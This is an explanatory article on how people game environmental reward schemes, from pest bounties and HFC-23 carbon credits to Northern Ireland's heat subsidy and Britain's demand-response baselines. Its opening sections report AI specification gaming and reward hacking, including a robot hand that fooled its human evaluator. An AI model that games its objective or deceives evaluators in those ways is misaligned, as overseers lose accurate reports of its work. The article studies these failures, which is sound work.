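# How people game automated environmental reward schemes, and what AI verification changes

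## What these schemes pay for, and what it means to game them

Environmental reward schemes pay people, firms or public bodies for reducing some harm, such as pollution, waste, energy use or pests. An automated scheme uses a formula to calculate the money or credits from a number supplied by a meter, satellite or phone app, often without anyone inspecting the site. Even a scheme with a single participant can be gamed. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes a captive dolphin in Mississippi whose handler rewarded it with fish for bringing in litter. The dolphin began storing litter in a corner of its enclosure and tearing off small pieces to earn more fish from the same litter.

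Rudner and Toner separate what a designer wants, the stand-in the designer writes down, and what happens. The handler presumably wanted a clean enclosure, the stand-in was fish for litter, and the outcome was a hoard of litter. AI researchers call this specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI company DeepMind, defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down. Its human example is a student who copies a classmate's homework for the marks and learns nothing.

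In the robot case, people write the reward and a learning algorithm does the optimising. In environmental schemes, the optimiser is a person or a firm, and the reward function is a public programme or a commercial product. A learning algorithm finds loopholes by trial and error, without needing to know what the designer meant. A property owner or a chemical company usually knows what the scheme is for, and can read the rulebook and calculate the payoff before acting. The law also has a role that it lacks in a simulator, because courts can punish people. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a strong optimiser can find an intricate wrong solution that a weaker one would miss, so small mistakes in the rule matter more as the optimiser improves. The same warning applies to environmental schemes, where a company with engineers and lawyers is a stronger optimiser than a household.

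Better AI has not solved the original problem. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Dharna, Lu and colleagues collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, many of them cases of gaming. They argue that today's large models can make the old failures worse. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for what models learn to do in training, and tests how far finished models exploit flaws in the tasks people give them.

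### The payment rule and four ways to game it

The party that collects the reward is the claimant. The baseline is the scheme's estimate of how much harm would have occurred without the reward. Most of the schemes that matter here use some version of one rule:

reward = price × (baseline − measured harm)

A hypothetical factory vents 1,000 tonnes of waste gas a year, under a scheme that pays $20 for each tonne avoided. The owner fits a burner that destroys 300 tonnes a year. The chimney meter then shows 700 tonnes, and the owner collects $20 × (1,000 − 700) = $6,000.

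The reward is often carbon credits instead of cash. Each credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent in another gas, that counts as avoided or removed. Buyers commonly use credits to offset their own emissions, so a credit that represents no real reduction can leave the atmosphere worse off than having no scheme at all.

A verifier decides whether a claim meets the conditions for payment. It may be a person, a fixed rule or a program. An AI verifier uses a machine-learning model to assess readings, images or documents. Digital MRV (measurement, reporting and verification) uses connected devices and software for most of this work.

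A claimant seldom controls the price. That leaves the baseline and the measured harm, and there are two ways to work on each.

If the scheme credits every tonne the burner destroys, the baseline rises with output, and the owner can make more gas in order to burn it. The owner runs the plant harder, produces 1,500 tonnes, burns 800 and collects $16,000. This is called manufactured harm, and it is profitable whenever a tonne earns more than it costs to make and destroy. Credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product of refrigerant manufacture, are a well-known case.

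Or the owner can skip the burner and inflate the baseline. If the scheme compares each year with an earlier one, an owner who usually vents 1,000 tonnes can vent 1,300 in the comparison year, then return to 1,000 and claim a reduction of 300. Arguing for a high baseline estimate has the same effect without venting extra gas. Households can inflate their baselines on a small scale where an electricity company rewards them for using less than they did on previous days.

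On the measurement side, the owner can spoof the sensor, for example by letting clean air into the sampling line until the meter shows 700 while the chimney still vents 1,000. People do much the same when they put a phone in a rocking device to earn rewards for steps they haven't taken. The last option is to use a blind spot, which is a time, place or quantity that the verifier does not observe. For example, the owner can send 300 tonnes up a second chimney that has no meter.

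| What the owner does | Baseline (tonnes) | Meter reading (tonnes) | Payment | Gas really vented (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits a burner honestly | 1,000 | 700 | $6,000 | 700 |
| Manufactures harm | 1,500 | 700 | $16,000 | 700 |
| Inflates the baseline | 1,300 | 1,000 | $6,000 | 1,000 |
| Spoofs the sensor | 1,000 | 700 | $6,000 | 1,000 |
| Uses a blind spot | 1,000 | 700 | $6,000 | 1,000 |

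The scheme's administrator can see every column except the last, and in those columns the honest owner, the spoofer and the owner with the second chimney are identical. In cases of manufactured harm and baseline inflation, the meter reading is accurate, so a better meter would make no difference.

Real cases do not always fit neatly into one category. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the human evaluator thought it had grasped the object. This is both a false input and a blind spot. When a scheme pays for items handed in, the baseline is not explicit. The reward is price × count, which assumes that each item represents one unit of harm removed. The dolphin broke that assumption by making more pieces out of the same litter.

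### What the records say about rats and cobras

Pest bounties pay for each item counted, and writers on perverse incentives rely heavily on two such bounties as examples. The evidence is much stronger for one than for the other.

In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi, afraid of plague, offered a few cents for each rat tail delivered to the police station. The historian Michael Vann said in an interview with Franceschini, *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* (2020), that after about three months officials discovered residents were farming rats, cutting off the tails and letting the animals go so that they could breed. Smugglers were also bringing rats into the city from all over Tonkin, the surrounding region.

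The tallies prove less than people assume. They fill about a hundred forms, from April to July, and record 7,000 to 14,000 kills on many days and more than 20,000 on the highest. The file doesn't explain these figures, and the two accounts of them differ. In the interview with Franceschini, Vann says the sewer workers refused the job and the bounty produced the apparent slaughter. In the version told on the radio programme Freakonomics, hired exterminators produced the large daily totals before the bounty began. The claim that farming happened rests on Vann's long archival work. The totals cannot show how many tails came from farms, and neither account gives a number.

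The more famous story, about cobras in Delhi, is made up, according to Le Breton's *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (2024). In the story, British officials paid for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect the reward, and the breeders released their snakes once the officials cancelled it. Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue group, searched archives for *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* and found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. The German economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" after the story in 2001.

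The group did find repeated suspicions that people were breeding snakes for the reward. The Madras government began paying two annas a snake in 1872, and the monthly count rose from 74 that March to 425,057 a year later. In May 1873 it halved the rate and limited the reward to cobras. That September a newspaper reported an allegation of breeding but doubted it, since the supply of wild snakes seemed unlimited. In 1877 the Bombay government wrote that higher rewards would encourage breeding, but cited no instance of it. When it asked the Bombay Natural History Society about this in 1887, the society's secretary answered that breeding in confinement was "highly improbable". He thought the rumour came from people who collected snake eggs and kept them until they hatched, to claim rewards for any venomous young. He approved of the practice, though some of those hatchlings would presumably have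 died in the wild without the government paying for them.

Edward Nicholson, who ran a trial reward in Bangalore in 1873, saw the logic too. At eight annas a cobra, villagers brought him as many as twenty at a time; at three annas, the supply fell away. According to the British Library's *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012), he predicted that a low reward would make no visible difference to the number of cobras, and that a high one would lead people to fetch cobras from distant places and keep them alive until they could sell them. The snake-rescue group wants the phrase "cobra effect" retired, and its records come from Madras, Bombay and Bengal, so some episode in Delhi remains possible. But the Delhi version has no known contemporary source, so it is safest to treat it as a parable.

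### Fraud, error and additionality

A claimant who games a scheme keeps to its literal terms, while one who commits fraud lies about having done so, which means some gaming is legal. Bogotá has rationed driving by the last digit of the number plate, and a professor there told Freakonomics that he and others bought a second car to get around the rule. Fake plates were available on a black market, but the penalties put people off. In Mexico City, many drivers also bought second cars, often older and less efficient ones, and total driving went up. These schemes restrict driving rather than pay people to drive less, but the same reasoning applies, because drivers could obey the rule about plates without serving its purpose of reducing traffic. Of the four kinds of gaming, sensor spoofing will nearly always be fraud, while manufactured harm may break no rule.

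The line between fraud and gaming can be hard to find. In 2007 Fort Benning, a US Army post in Georgia, began paying hunters $40 for each wild pig's tail they turned in with a sheet stating where and how they had killed the animal. Nearby meat processors told Freakonomics of people trying to get tails from farm pigs. Turning in a farm pig's tail with an invented location would be fraud, though the staff who ran the bounty had no record of it happening. One processor also spoke of people who would kill a pregnant sow and want the tails of her unborn piglets. If the hunter shot the sow on the post and filled in the sheet truthfully, whether the extra tails were fraud or gaming would depend on whether an unborn piglet counts as a pig, which the people who wrote the rule had probably never considered. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with machines, whose clever and bad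 solutions lie on a spectrum with no objective test to tell them apart.

An honest mistake can lead to the same wrong payment as cheating. Nicholson described the sort of townsman who would turn up with a harmless snake noosed to the end of a long stick, followed by a crowd admiring his courage. If Nicholson had paid him, the money would have bought nothing. An experienced snake-catcher could have brought in the same snake in bad faith. The two men differ in what they knew, and a sensor reading holds no evidence of that.

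Additionality is the requirement that the rewarded reduction would not have happened without the reward. A claimant can fail it even with truthful papers and an accurate meter. Bill Brickner, a retired master sergeant at Fort Benning, hunted pigs for recreation. The $40 reward changed nothing when he would have shot the pig anyway. But Brickner also said that the money covered petrol and ammunition and gave him a reason to stay out all day, so some of the rewarded kills may well have been additional, though even the hunters probably couldn't say which. Failing additionality becomes gaming when a claimant hides that they had already decided to act, as the factory owner would by ordering the burner first and then applying for the reward as though it had prompted the purchase.

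A scheme can also fail with very little gaming. Fort Benning spent about $125,000 on a pig bounty over three years, and the pig population grew. Few of the people Freakonomics interviewed thought cheating was widespread. A drought had ended, so there was more food in the woods, and the post was giving hunters free canteen leftovers to use as bait. Rob Holtfreter, the wildlife researcher who monitored the bounty, said hunters might shoot three or four pigs from a group of fifteen or twenty, and the rest would keep eating.

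## When it pays to produce more of the harm

A hunter at Fort Benning could have made money by breeding pigs only if raising and killing one cost him less than the $40 he received for its tail. The same test works for any scheme that pays by the unit. Manufactured harm is profitable when

reward per unit > cost of producing the unit + cost of removing it

Factories can meet this condition more easily than pig breeders, because industrial waste usually comes with something they can sell, and the product's buyers already cover most of the cost of making the waste. Suppose a product costs c dollars a tonne to make and sells for s. Each tonne of product leaves w tonnes of waste gas. The scheme gives g credits for each tonne of waste destroyed, a credit sells for p, and destroying a tonne of waste costs d. Making one more tonne of product then pays whenever

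s + w × (p × g − d) > c

Without credits, the factory stops producing when the price s falls below the cost c. With credits, it can sell at a loss and still make a profit overall. If w × (p × g − d) is larger than c, the factory doesn't need customers and could release the product into the air. The owner can also keep output the same and run the process badly to increase w.

### A waste gas worth more than the product

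Factories make the gas HCFC-22 for refrigerators and air conditioners, and as a raw material for plastics. The process also produces HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. HFC-23 isn't toxic and has few buyers, so factories usually vent it unless a rule forbids it. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, created the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), through which projects in developing countries earned credits that richer countries could count towards their targets. Its rules treated one tonne of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so destroying a tonne earned about 11,700 credits.

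The UNFCCC's *Issues arising from the implementation of potential project activities* (2005), a paper by the UN's climate secretariat, gives the arithmetic for a single factory. It assumes that making a tonne of the refrigerant HCFC-22 produces 29 kilograms of HFC-23 as waste, a ratio of 2.9%. Each tonne of refrigerant then earns 0.029 × 11,700 = 339 credits, which the secretariat reduced to 335 to allow for emissions from burning the waste. Destroying the HFC-23 costs up to $6 per kilogram, or about $175 per tonne of refrigerant.

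| Per tonne of HCFC-22 | Credits at $5 | Credits at $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Income from 335 credits | $1,675 | $3,350 |
| Cost of destroying the waste | $175 | $175 |
| Net income | $1,500 | $3,175 |
| Net income after a 65% tax on credit income | about $410 | about $1,000 |

The refrigerant sold for $1,000 to $2,000 a tonne, so at $10 a credit the waste was worth more than the product. The last row is there because China, which had most of the factories, taxed their credit revenue at 65%, according to Munnings, Leard and Bento's *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (2016). The tax removed much of the margin, but credit prices also rose well above $10, peaking above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*.

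Raising the waste ratio could pay even better than raising output. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and its owner lets the waste ratio rise from 1.5% to 3%. The factory produces 150 more tonnes of HFC-23, which bring in 1.755 million credits, or $17.55 million at $10 each. Destroying the gas costs $900,000. The owner also loses some refrigerant, because raw material that becomes HFC-23 can't become HCFC-22. Even if each extra tonne of waste meant two fewer tonnes of refrigerant, at $2,000 a tonne, the loss would be only $600,000. That leaves about $16 million before the Chinese tax and $4.6 million after it.

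### Two caps that became targets

The CDM's Executive Board approved the first method for crediting HFC-23 in July 2003 and suspended it in September 2004. That October Lambert Schneider, writing for the Öko-Institut, a German research body, warned that credit income would have large effects on the cost of producing HCFC-22. The board's revised method admitted only existing factories, so nobody could build a new one for the credits. It also set two caps from each factory's own records for 2000 to 2004. Refrigerant output counted only up to the factory's highest annual output in those years. The waste ratio counted only up to the lowest annual ratio in those years, or 3% if that was lower. The annual award was therefore roughly

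credits = 11,700 × (output, up to its cap) × (waste ratio, up to its cap)

An owner who stays below either cap gives up credits worth far more than they cost, while going above a cap earns no extra credits. Owners therefore profit most by running at both caps, or slightly over them to be safe.

Most factories ran at the cap. The campaign group Carbon Market Watch (then called CDM Watch) reviewed 163 monitoring reports from the registered projects for *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a formal request to the board. At eleven factories, the waste ratio during crediting was at or just above the cap. The ratio at most factories had varied much more in the years before crediting.

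Two factories reached their output caps before the crediting year ended and could earn nothing more from HFC-23 that year. Both ran at much lower waste ratios in those months. The Changshu Haike factory in China averaged 1.1% from December 2008 to April 2009. Its lowest annual ratio before the scheme had been 1.64%, which set its waste-ratio cap. In a month that earned credits, dropping from 1.64% to 1.1% would have cost the owner about 63 credits for each tonne of refrigerant, or $630 at $10 each. The other factory, Quimobásicos in Mexico, followed the same pattern. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider 2011, *Climate Policy*) found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it, and that CDM rules seemed to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 they made.

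Output also followed the scheme's calendar. One Chinese factory made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its cap, then cut back or shut down, and started again on 1 May, the first day of the next crediting year. In its *Note on AM0001*, the CDM Meth Panel, which advises the board on technical matters, counted twelve factories that stopped at the cap, six that exceeded it and two that stayed below it.

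A waste ratio can change for innocent reasons. The panel listed the factory's load, the type and age of the catalyst and other operating conditions, and noted that owners ordinarily want a low ratio because waste uses up raw material. Load does not explain the drop at Changshu Haike, where refrigerant output stayed in its usual range, but a fresh catalyst might. Two factories are also a small sample. The output pattern is harder to put down to chance, since there is no reason for customers' demand for refrigerant to run out at each factory's cap or revive on the first day of a crediting year. But it does not show that the world made more HCFC-22. The panel thought the credited factories might have taken business from newer ones outside the scheme, which probably had lower waste ratios.

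Some owners seem to have passed up the money. Over several years, three factories ran sometimes above and sometimes below their ratio cap, and two produced less refrigerant than they could have claimed for. Carbon Market Watch suggested the owners either did not want to game the scheme or had not noticed that they could.

The World Bank, which had invested in HFC-23 credits, defended the method in a Q&A on its website. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA, 2010), a campaign group, accused the Bank of dismissing all the evidence.

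### Why the board found it hard to refuse

The board suspended the method again in 2010, after its panel confirmed major loopholes, according to CDM Watch (2011). The argument then turned to how low to set the ratio cap. Carbon Market Watch had asked for 0.2%. The revision sent to the board in May 2011 offered 1% or 1.4%, and CDM Watch (2011) objected that even 1% would not stop production from shifting towards credited factories. In its *Request to the Meth Panel related to the draft revised methodology AM0001*, the CDM Executive Board was still weighing 1% against 1.2%, and it settled on 1%.

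At the old maximum of 3%, a tonne of refrigerant earned 351 credits. A cap of 1% allows 117, and a cap of 0.2% allows 23. At $10 each, even 117 credits are worth $1,170, about what the refrigerant sold for. The 1% cap removed most of the incentive to run a factory badly, because few factories could get their ratio below 1%, but they still had a reason to make more refrigerant than customers wanted.

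Calel (2011), in a comment on Schneider's article, argued that adjusting the cap did not address the underlying problem. To illustrate his model, suppose a factory would emit 100 units of gas without a burner and 10 with one, and its owner would otherwise invest in a business that emits 5. The board would prefer the other business, but the owner decides first. Once the factory is running, the board can issue credits, which persuade the owner to install the burner and leave 10 units, or refuse them and leave 100. It issues the credits. The owner foresees this and builds the factory, so emissions end up at 10 instead of 5, even though the board knew the true baseline. Calel showed that this can happen when owners bear little of the harm their emissions cause and the burner is cheap and effective, conditions that HFC-23 fits unusually well.

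Calel concluded that the board could not credibly promise to cut the credits, but it did cut them, and the buyers went further. The European Union barred companies in its carbon market from using HFC-23 credits after April 2013, and New Zealand had imposed its own ban the previous December. A buyer can refuse credits more easily than the board in Calel's model can, because it does not have to choose between paying a particular factory and letting it vent the gas. But refusing credits still leaves the gas to be dealt with. Calel preferred another of Schneider's proposals, paying for the burners directly from an international fund. An owner who receives only the cost of destroying the gas gains nothing by producing more of it.

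### Russia without the caps

The Kyoto Protocol's second crediting scheme, Joint Implementation, let host governments in industrialised countries approve projects and issue credits themselves. Two chemical companies in Russia, KCKK Polymer and HaloPolymer Perm, earned credits under the scheme for burning HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6). SF6 is used in electrical equipment, and some escapes as waste when factories make it. The scheme counted each tonne of SF6 as 23,900 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

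Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, compared waste at four production facilities before and after the crediting rules changed. For 2008 and 2009, two of the three projects had used the CDM's method with its caps. In June 2011 they dropped the caps and backdated the change to January 2010. Waste of both gases jumped from the second quarter of 2011 to levels unprecedented at either site and stayed there, according to Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*. Most of the increase came from more waste per tonne of product, and little from higher output. The third project never had caps. At HaloPolymer Perm, waste SF6 reached 16.9% of useful output, against 2% before credits were available, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production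 of Greenhouse Gases*.

Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that the Russian projects received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66% to 79% of all the credits they earned while uncapped. Credits sold for more than €10 in mid-2011, so the excess would have been worth around €300 million at that price, though the market later fell below €1. This is stronger evidence than the CDM data because several production lines changed at the same time as the rule. Judging by the Russian numbers, the CDM's caps, despite their faults, also seem to have prevented worse abuse.

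It is less clear how much of the extra gas existed. Russia's national inventory listed SF6 emissions of 28 to 53 tonnes a year from 2000 to 2007, yet the projects claimed to prevent 93 to 199 tonnes a year. In some periods the operators reported burning more HFC-23 than they had generated. According to the original project documents, both sites were already burning part of their HFC-23 before the scheme, and the auditor Det Norske Veritas confirmed this. According to the revised documents, they had burned none, and another auditor, Bureau Veritas, confirmed that. The data could mean that the factories really made more waste gas or that they invented some of it. Kollmuss told The Daily Star in *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*, "As researchers we can not prove the fraud."

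The climate damage is much the same in either case because it comes from buyers using the excess credits, not from the waste, as Yeo (2015) explains in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*.

### Did the credits raise emissions overall?

The CDM's caps also withheld credit for real reductions. A factory that produced above its cap and burned all its HFC-23 got no credit for destroying the HFC-23 from the extra production. Munnings and colleagues compared these uncredited reductions with the empty credits at twelve projects, eleven in China and one in Mexico, between 2006 and 2013. The projects accounted for about 84% of the HFC-23 that the CDM covered. The researchers compared the baseline the board had assigned each factory with three projections of what the factory would have emitted without the scheme.

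| Projection of emissions without the CDM | Credits with no reduction behind them | Reductions that earned no credit | Net effect on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11,484 | 3,507 | +7,977 |
| Intermediate | 5,926 | 5,941 | −15 |
| High | 187 | 34,187 | −34,000 |

The figures are tonnes of HFC-23. Under the intermediate projection, which Munnings and colleagues favour, the two kinds of error cancel almost exactly. Under the high projection, the scheme prevented the equivalent of 503 million tonnes of carbon dioxide beyond what it paid for. The paper's largest figure, a cut of 555 million tonnes, comes from a benchmark in which nobody games the rules. In the harshest case, where two factories would have produced nothing without the credits, net emissions rise by 147 million tonnes.

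The answer depends almost entirely on the projection. The low one assumes that factories would have fitted burners voluntarily, but Munnings and colleagues knew of none in developing countries that had done so outside the CDM. In the high one, emissions nearly triple between 2002 and 2013. It applies a growth rate for the whole developing world, including new factories, to a group of old factories that the rules barred new ones from joining. The intermediate projection is therefore the most believable, but it rests on the judgement of one industry expert, Archie McCulloch. It also starts from each factory's 2002 emissions and only rises from there, so it doesn't account for a factory like Changshu Haike, which might well have run more cleanly without credits.

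Still, the paper fairly corrects the idea that the HFC-23 credits were worthless. Under all three projections, most of them represented gas that factories would otherwise have vented. A net effect near zero is also compatible with a lot of gaming. Under the intermediate projection, about 69 million credits, issued for 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23, represented no reduction in emissions. On average, buyers got what they paid for only because the caps were strict enough elsewhere to make up the difference.

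### What happened when the money stopped

Scientists can estimate global emissions of HFC-23 from its concentration in air samples, without relying on factory reports. While factories were earning credits for burning the gas, these estimates agreed reasonably well with reported emissions. A gap opened only after 2014, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which serves the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on gases that deplete the ozone layer. The earlier agreement is good evidence that the factories burned the gas they claimed credits for, but it can't show whether they produced extra gas in order to burn it, because burned gas never reaches the air.

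HFC-23 destruction under the CDM had fallen to nothing by the end of 2014. China and India then reported large cuts of their own, but emissions rose to a peak of 17,300 tonnes in 2019, according to *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024). The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol has required its members since 2020 to destroy HFC-23 as far as possible. Emissions fell to 14,000 tonnes in 2023, still five times what countries had reported for 2021. That is equivalent to about 207 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, since HFC-23 is now rated at 14,800 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide.

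The treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel (2025) estimated that the gap between measured and reported emissions was 15,000 tonnes at its widest, and 11,000 to 12,500 tonnes in 2023. Using readings from Gosan, a station on a South Korean island, scientists estimate that eastern China emitted 5,600 tonnes in 2023, give or take 700. China had reported 900 for the whole country. The Ozone Secretariat (2026) reports that this difference makes up about 40% of the global gap, though eastern China's emissions have fallen from 8,000 tonnes in 2019. Many other regions have no monitoring station close enough to estimate their emissions, so nobody knows where the rest of the gap comes from.

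Calel's model predicts this kind of outcome. A factory that loses its credits no longer gains from running its incinerator. Incinerators can destroy 99.9% of the gas for little money, according to Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*, but venting it is free. However, a monitoring station measures gas from a whole region, so it cannot separate the formerly credited factories from the newer ones that the CDM had always excluded, and those newer factories may account for much of the gas. The Ozone Secretariat lists two possible explanations, that factories destroyed less than they reported or that emissions from some other source began rising in 2015, and describes a clear understanding as elusive. The treaty's members have since asked for further analysis, and the Secretariat invited countries with HCFC-22 factories to explain voluntarily,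 by February 2026, how they arrive at their figures.

### Paying for heat in Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland's Renewable Heat Incentive met the profit condition much more simply. From November 2012 the government paid businesses for each kilowatt-hour of heat they produced from renewable fuel, usually wood pellets, and promised to keep paying for twenty years. Owners of the most popular size of boiler, just under 100 kilowatts, initially received 5.9 pence per kilowatt-hour, while the consultants who worked on the tariff had estimated the fuel cost at 4.39 pence. There was nothing to remove afterwards, so the payment only had to exceed the cost of the fuel.

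Under the scheme, which newspapers called "cash for ash", payments exceeded the cost of fuel even after accounting for the energy boilers waste. If 15% of the energy is lost, a kilowatt-hour of heat costs about 5.2 pence. A 99-kilowatt boiler that ran day and night for a year would produce about 867,000 kilowatt-hours, burn about £45,000 worth of pellets and earn its owner £51,000. The owner would make £6,000 even if nobody needed the heat.

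People could game Northern Ireland's scheme even if the heat meters were accurate, because it had no lower rate for heavy use and no cap on the heat that one boiler could be paid for. Great Britain's version paid a much lower rate once a boiler had produced the equivalent of 1,314 hours at full power in a year, so running it for longer cost more in fuel than it earned. Northern Ireland introduced a lower second rate for new applicants in November 2015, after a rush to join on the old terms, and closed the scheme to newcomers the following February.

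In March 2020, a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Patrick Coghlin found that the tariff, with no lower tier or cap, gave owners a reason to produce heat they had no use for. Anyone could have found this central flaw by comparing the tariff with the price of fuel. The inquiry examined how the scheme was designed and run, and did not count how many claimants had produced heat they didn't need. Long running hours alone don't prove that they did, because many of the boilers heated poultry sheds, which need warmth for much of the year, and a farmer who used to economise on heating might reasonably have stopped. The inquiry found some of the behaviour of officials, ministers and their advisers unacceptable, but it blamed the scheme's failure on an accumulation of errors and omissions rather than on corrupt or malicious activity.

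### Manure credits, an open case

Many pig and dairy farms flush manure into open ponds, where it rots without air and gives off methane. A farmer can cover the pond or build a digester, a closed tank that speeds up the process, and burn the gas. Carbon markets pay for the methane destroyed. Critics say these carbon credits encourage farmers to keep more animals, which would be manufactured harm. They also say the farmers would have built the digesters anyway, which would be a failure of additionality.

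The evidence for the second complaint is fairly good. In *Evidence of non-additional pig manure offset projects* (April 2026), Badgley and Chay examined the paperwork of 74 Chinese pig projects that together expect 19.2 million credits a year. To qualify, a project has to show that it would be a poor investment without the credits. Badgley and Chay found 49 projects that planned to use the energy from their methane on the farm but left the savings out of their investment calculations. They estimated those savings from government figures on farm energy spending and compared the savings with the extra income each project had said it needed.

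One project covers eight farms in Guangdong province, which sell about 853,000 pigs a year. By its own figures, the project fell 3.46 million yuan a year short of being worth doing. The farms' energy costs are about 12.86 million yuan a year, and the project's generators could supply all the electricity they need. If the pig barns used only a fifth of that electricity, the savings would more than cover the shortfall. Across the sample, projects like this one account for 5.95 million of the 19.2 million expected credits, or 31%.

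Most of the credits passed the same test. The 49 projects are expected to generate 16 million credits a year in total, and for about 10 million of those, the energy savings were too small to make up the income the project needed. The other 25 projects either produced no usable energy or had counted the savings properly. Passing doesn't prove that a project is additional, since its other figures may be wrong, but Badgley and Chay found no fault of this kind in more than two-thirds of the credits.

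Their method cannot test the first complaint because it uses each farm's pig numbers as the project reported them and does not check for changes over time. Registrations did surge after 2021, from about two new projects a year to 102 in a few years, 96 of them Chinese pig projects, but that is little evidence of a change in the number of pigs.

The profit condition suggests that any effect on herds would be small, at least in China. The Guangdong project's expected 423,531 credits a year come to about half a credit for each pig sold. At a hypothetical $10 a credit, that adds about $5 per pig, before the cost of the digester. This is a small part of what a farmer gets for a full-grown pig, whereas HFC-23 credits could be worth more than the refrigerant. The extra $5 might still sway a farmer who was barely breaking even, and far more generous credits could have a larger effect.

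To show that credits made herds grow, researchers would need to compare the change in herd size after each digester was installed with the change at similar farms that had none. A before-and-after count alone would mislead, because African swine fever reached China in 2018 and killed a large share of the country's pigs, so many farms were restocking in the early 2020s, when most of these projects signed up.

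## Raising the baseline

Grid operators and electricity companies often pay customers to use less power when supply is tight or expensive, which is called demand response. The operator pays for the difference between the customer's meter reading and a baseline, which is usually based on the customer's own past use.

A customer can inflate this baseline by using more electricity than usual while the operator is collecting the data. The operator then plans for a reduction that doesn't happen, and other customers pay for it through their bills. An electricity customer may need to use extra power for only a few hours, whereas a refrigerant factory had to keep making HFC-23 for as long as its owner wanted credits.

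### The Demand Flexibility Service

Britain's grid operator, now called NESO, launched the Demand Flexibility Service in November 2022, when the war in Ukraine had put gas supplies at risk. By the following March, it had asked customers to use less electricity on 22 occasions, 20 of them tests, and 1.6 million households and businesses had taken part. Customers joined through electricity suppliers or companies with phone apps. NESO guaranteed these companies at least £3 for each kilowatt-hour saved, according to the Centre for Sustainable Energy's *Household engagement with the Demand Flexibility Service 2022/23* (2023), and each company decided how much to pass on.

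NESO's *The Demand Flexibility Service Smart Meter Data Evaluation* describes how each household's baseline was calculated. The starting figure was the household's average use at the same time of day over the previous ten working days, excluding days with events. NESO then compared the household's use from four hours to one hour before the event with its usual use in those hours. It raised the whole baseline by the difference if use was higher than usual, and lowered it if use was lower.

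This "in-day adjustment" was meant to allow for the weather. On a cold afternoon, a home with electric heating uses more than its ten-day average and would probably keep doing so into the evening. But customers usually heard about an event the day before, so if it started at 5pm, they knew their use between 1pm and 4pm would help set their reward.

### When wasting electricity pays

Suppose a household uses x extra kilowatt-hours during the window. Its average use over those three hours rises by x ÷ 3 kilowatts, and its baseline rises by the same amount. If the event lasts h hours and the reward is p per kilowatt-hour, the household gains

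extra payment = p × h × (x ÷ 3)

If electricity costs c per kilowatt-hour, wasting it pays whenever

p × h ÷ 3 > c

Octopus Energy, whose customers delivered the largest share of the savings, paid them £2.25 per kilowatt-hour in test events, according to Utility Week's *Demand reduction measured in last winter's DFS is 'too optimistic'*. In a one-hour event, each extra kilowatt-hour used in the window therefore earned the customer 75p. A customer who paid 41p per kilowatt-hour could make 34p on each one by running an empty oven. The risk was small because a household whose use went up during the event received nothing but paid no penalty.

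The adjustment also overpaid people who were doing what NESO wanted. For example, if a household usually puts 3 kilowatt-hours into its car during the event hour and charges the car in the window instead, it cuts its evening use by 3 kilowatt-hours. But the charging also raises its baseline by 1, so it is paid for 4.

Utility Week's *Demand Flexibility Service was vulnerable to 'gaming'* (2023) reported that some Octopus customers had worked this out and explained it to others on internet forums. One claimed to spend about £45 on electricity for each event and receive £220. At 41p, £45 buys 110 kilowatt-hours. Using all of it within the window would raise the baseline for a one-hour event by 37 kilowatt-hours, worth £82 at the test price. The profit would be £37, well short of the £175 implied by the post. A reward of £220 would need a measured reduction of 98 kilowatt-hours in one hour.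 The household would have had to cut the other 61 from its ordinary evening use, but the average home in NESO's data used about 8 kilowatt-hours in a whole day.

The claim fits better with the two live events, on 23 and 24 January 2023, when companies could bid for more than the guaranteed price. NESO paid them an average of £4.56 per kilowatt-hour, according to Utility Week's *Demand Flexibility Service adjusted to prevent gaming*. At £4 per kilowatt-hour, 110 kilowatt-hours in a ninety-minute event would bring in almost exactly £220. The post implied that the customer earned that much at every session, which could not have happened, but they may have earned it on an exceptional day.

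Most homes could not use 110 kilowatt-hours in three hours, but this customer reported having a three-phase supply, two electric cars, a battery, a heat pump, an immersion heater and underfloor heating. The household could later use the electricity stored in the cars and the battery, so the real cost was probably below £45. Another customer made a smaller, more believable claim of using 30 kilowatt-hours in the window, which would have made a profit of about £10 per test event at the same prices.

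### How many households did it

The Centre for Sustainable Energy asked 23,717 participants how they usually responded to an event. Eight percent said their main approach was to move their electricity use into the hours just before it, and another 8% ranked this second. The survey could not distinguish people who shifted their normal use from people who inflated it. Some certainly inflated it, since three participants who kept diaries for the researchers described warming their homes with electric heaters before an event, when they would normally have used gas.

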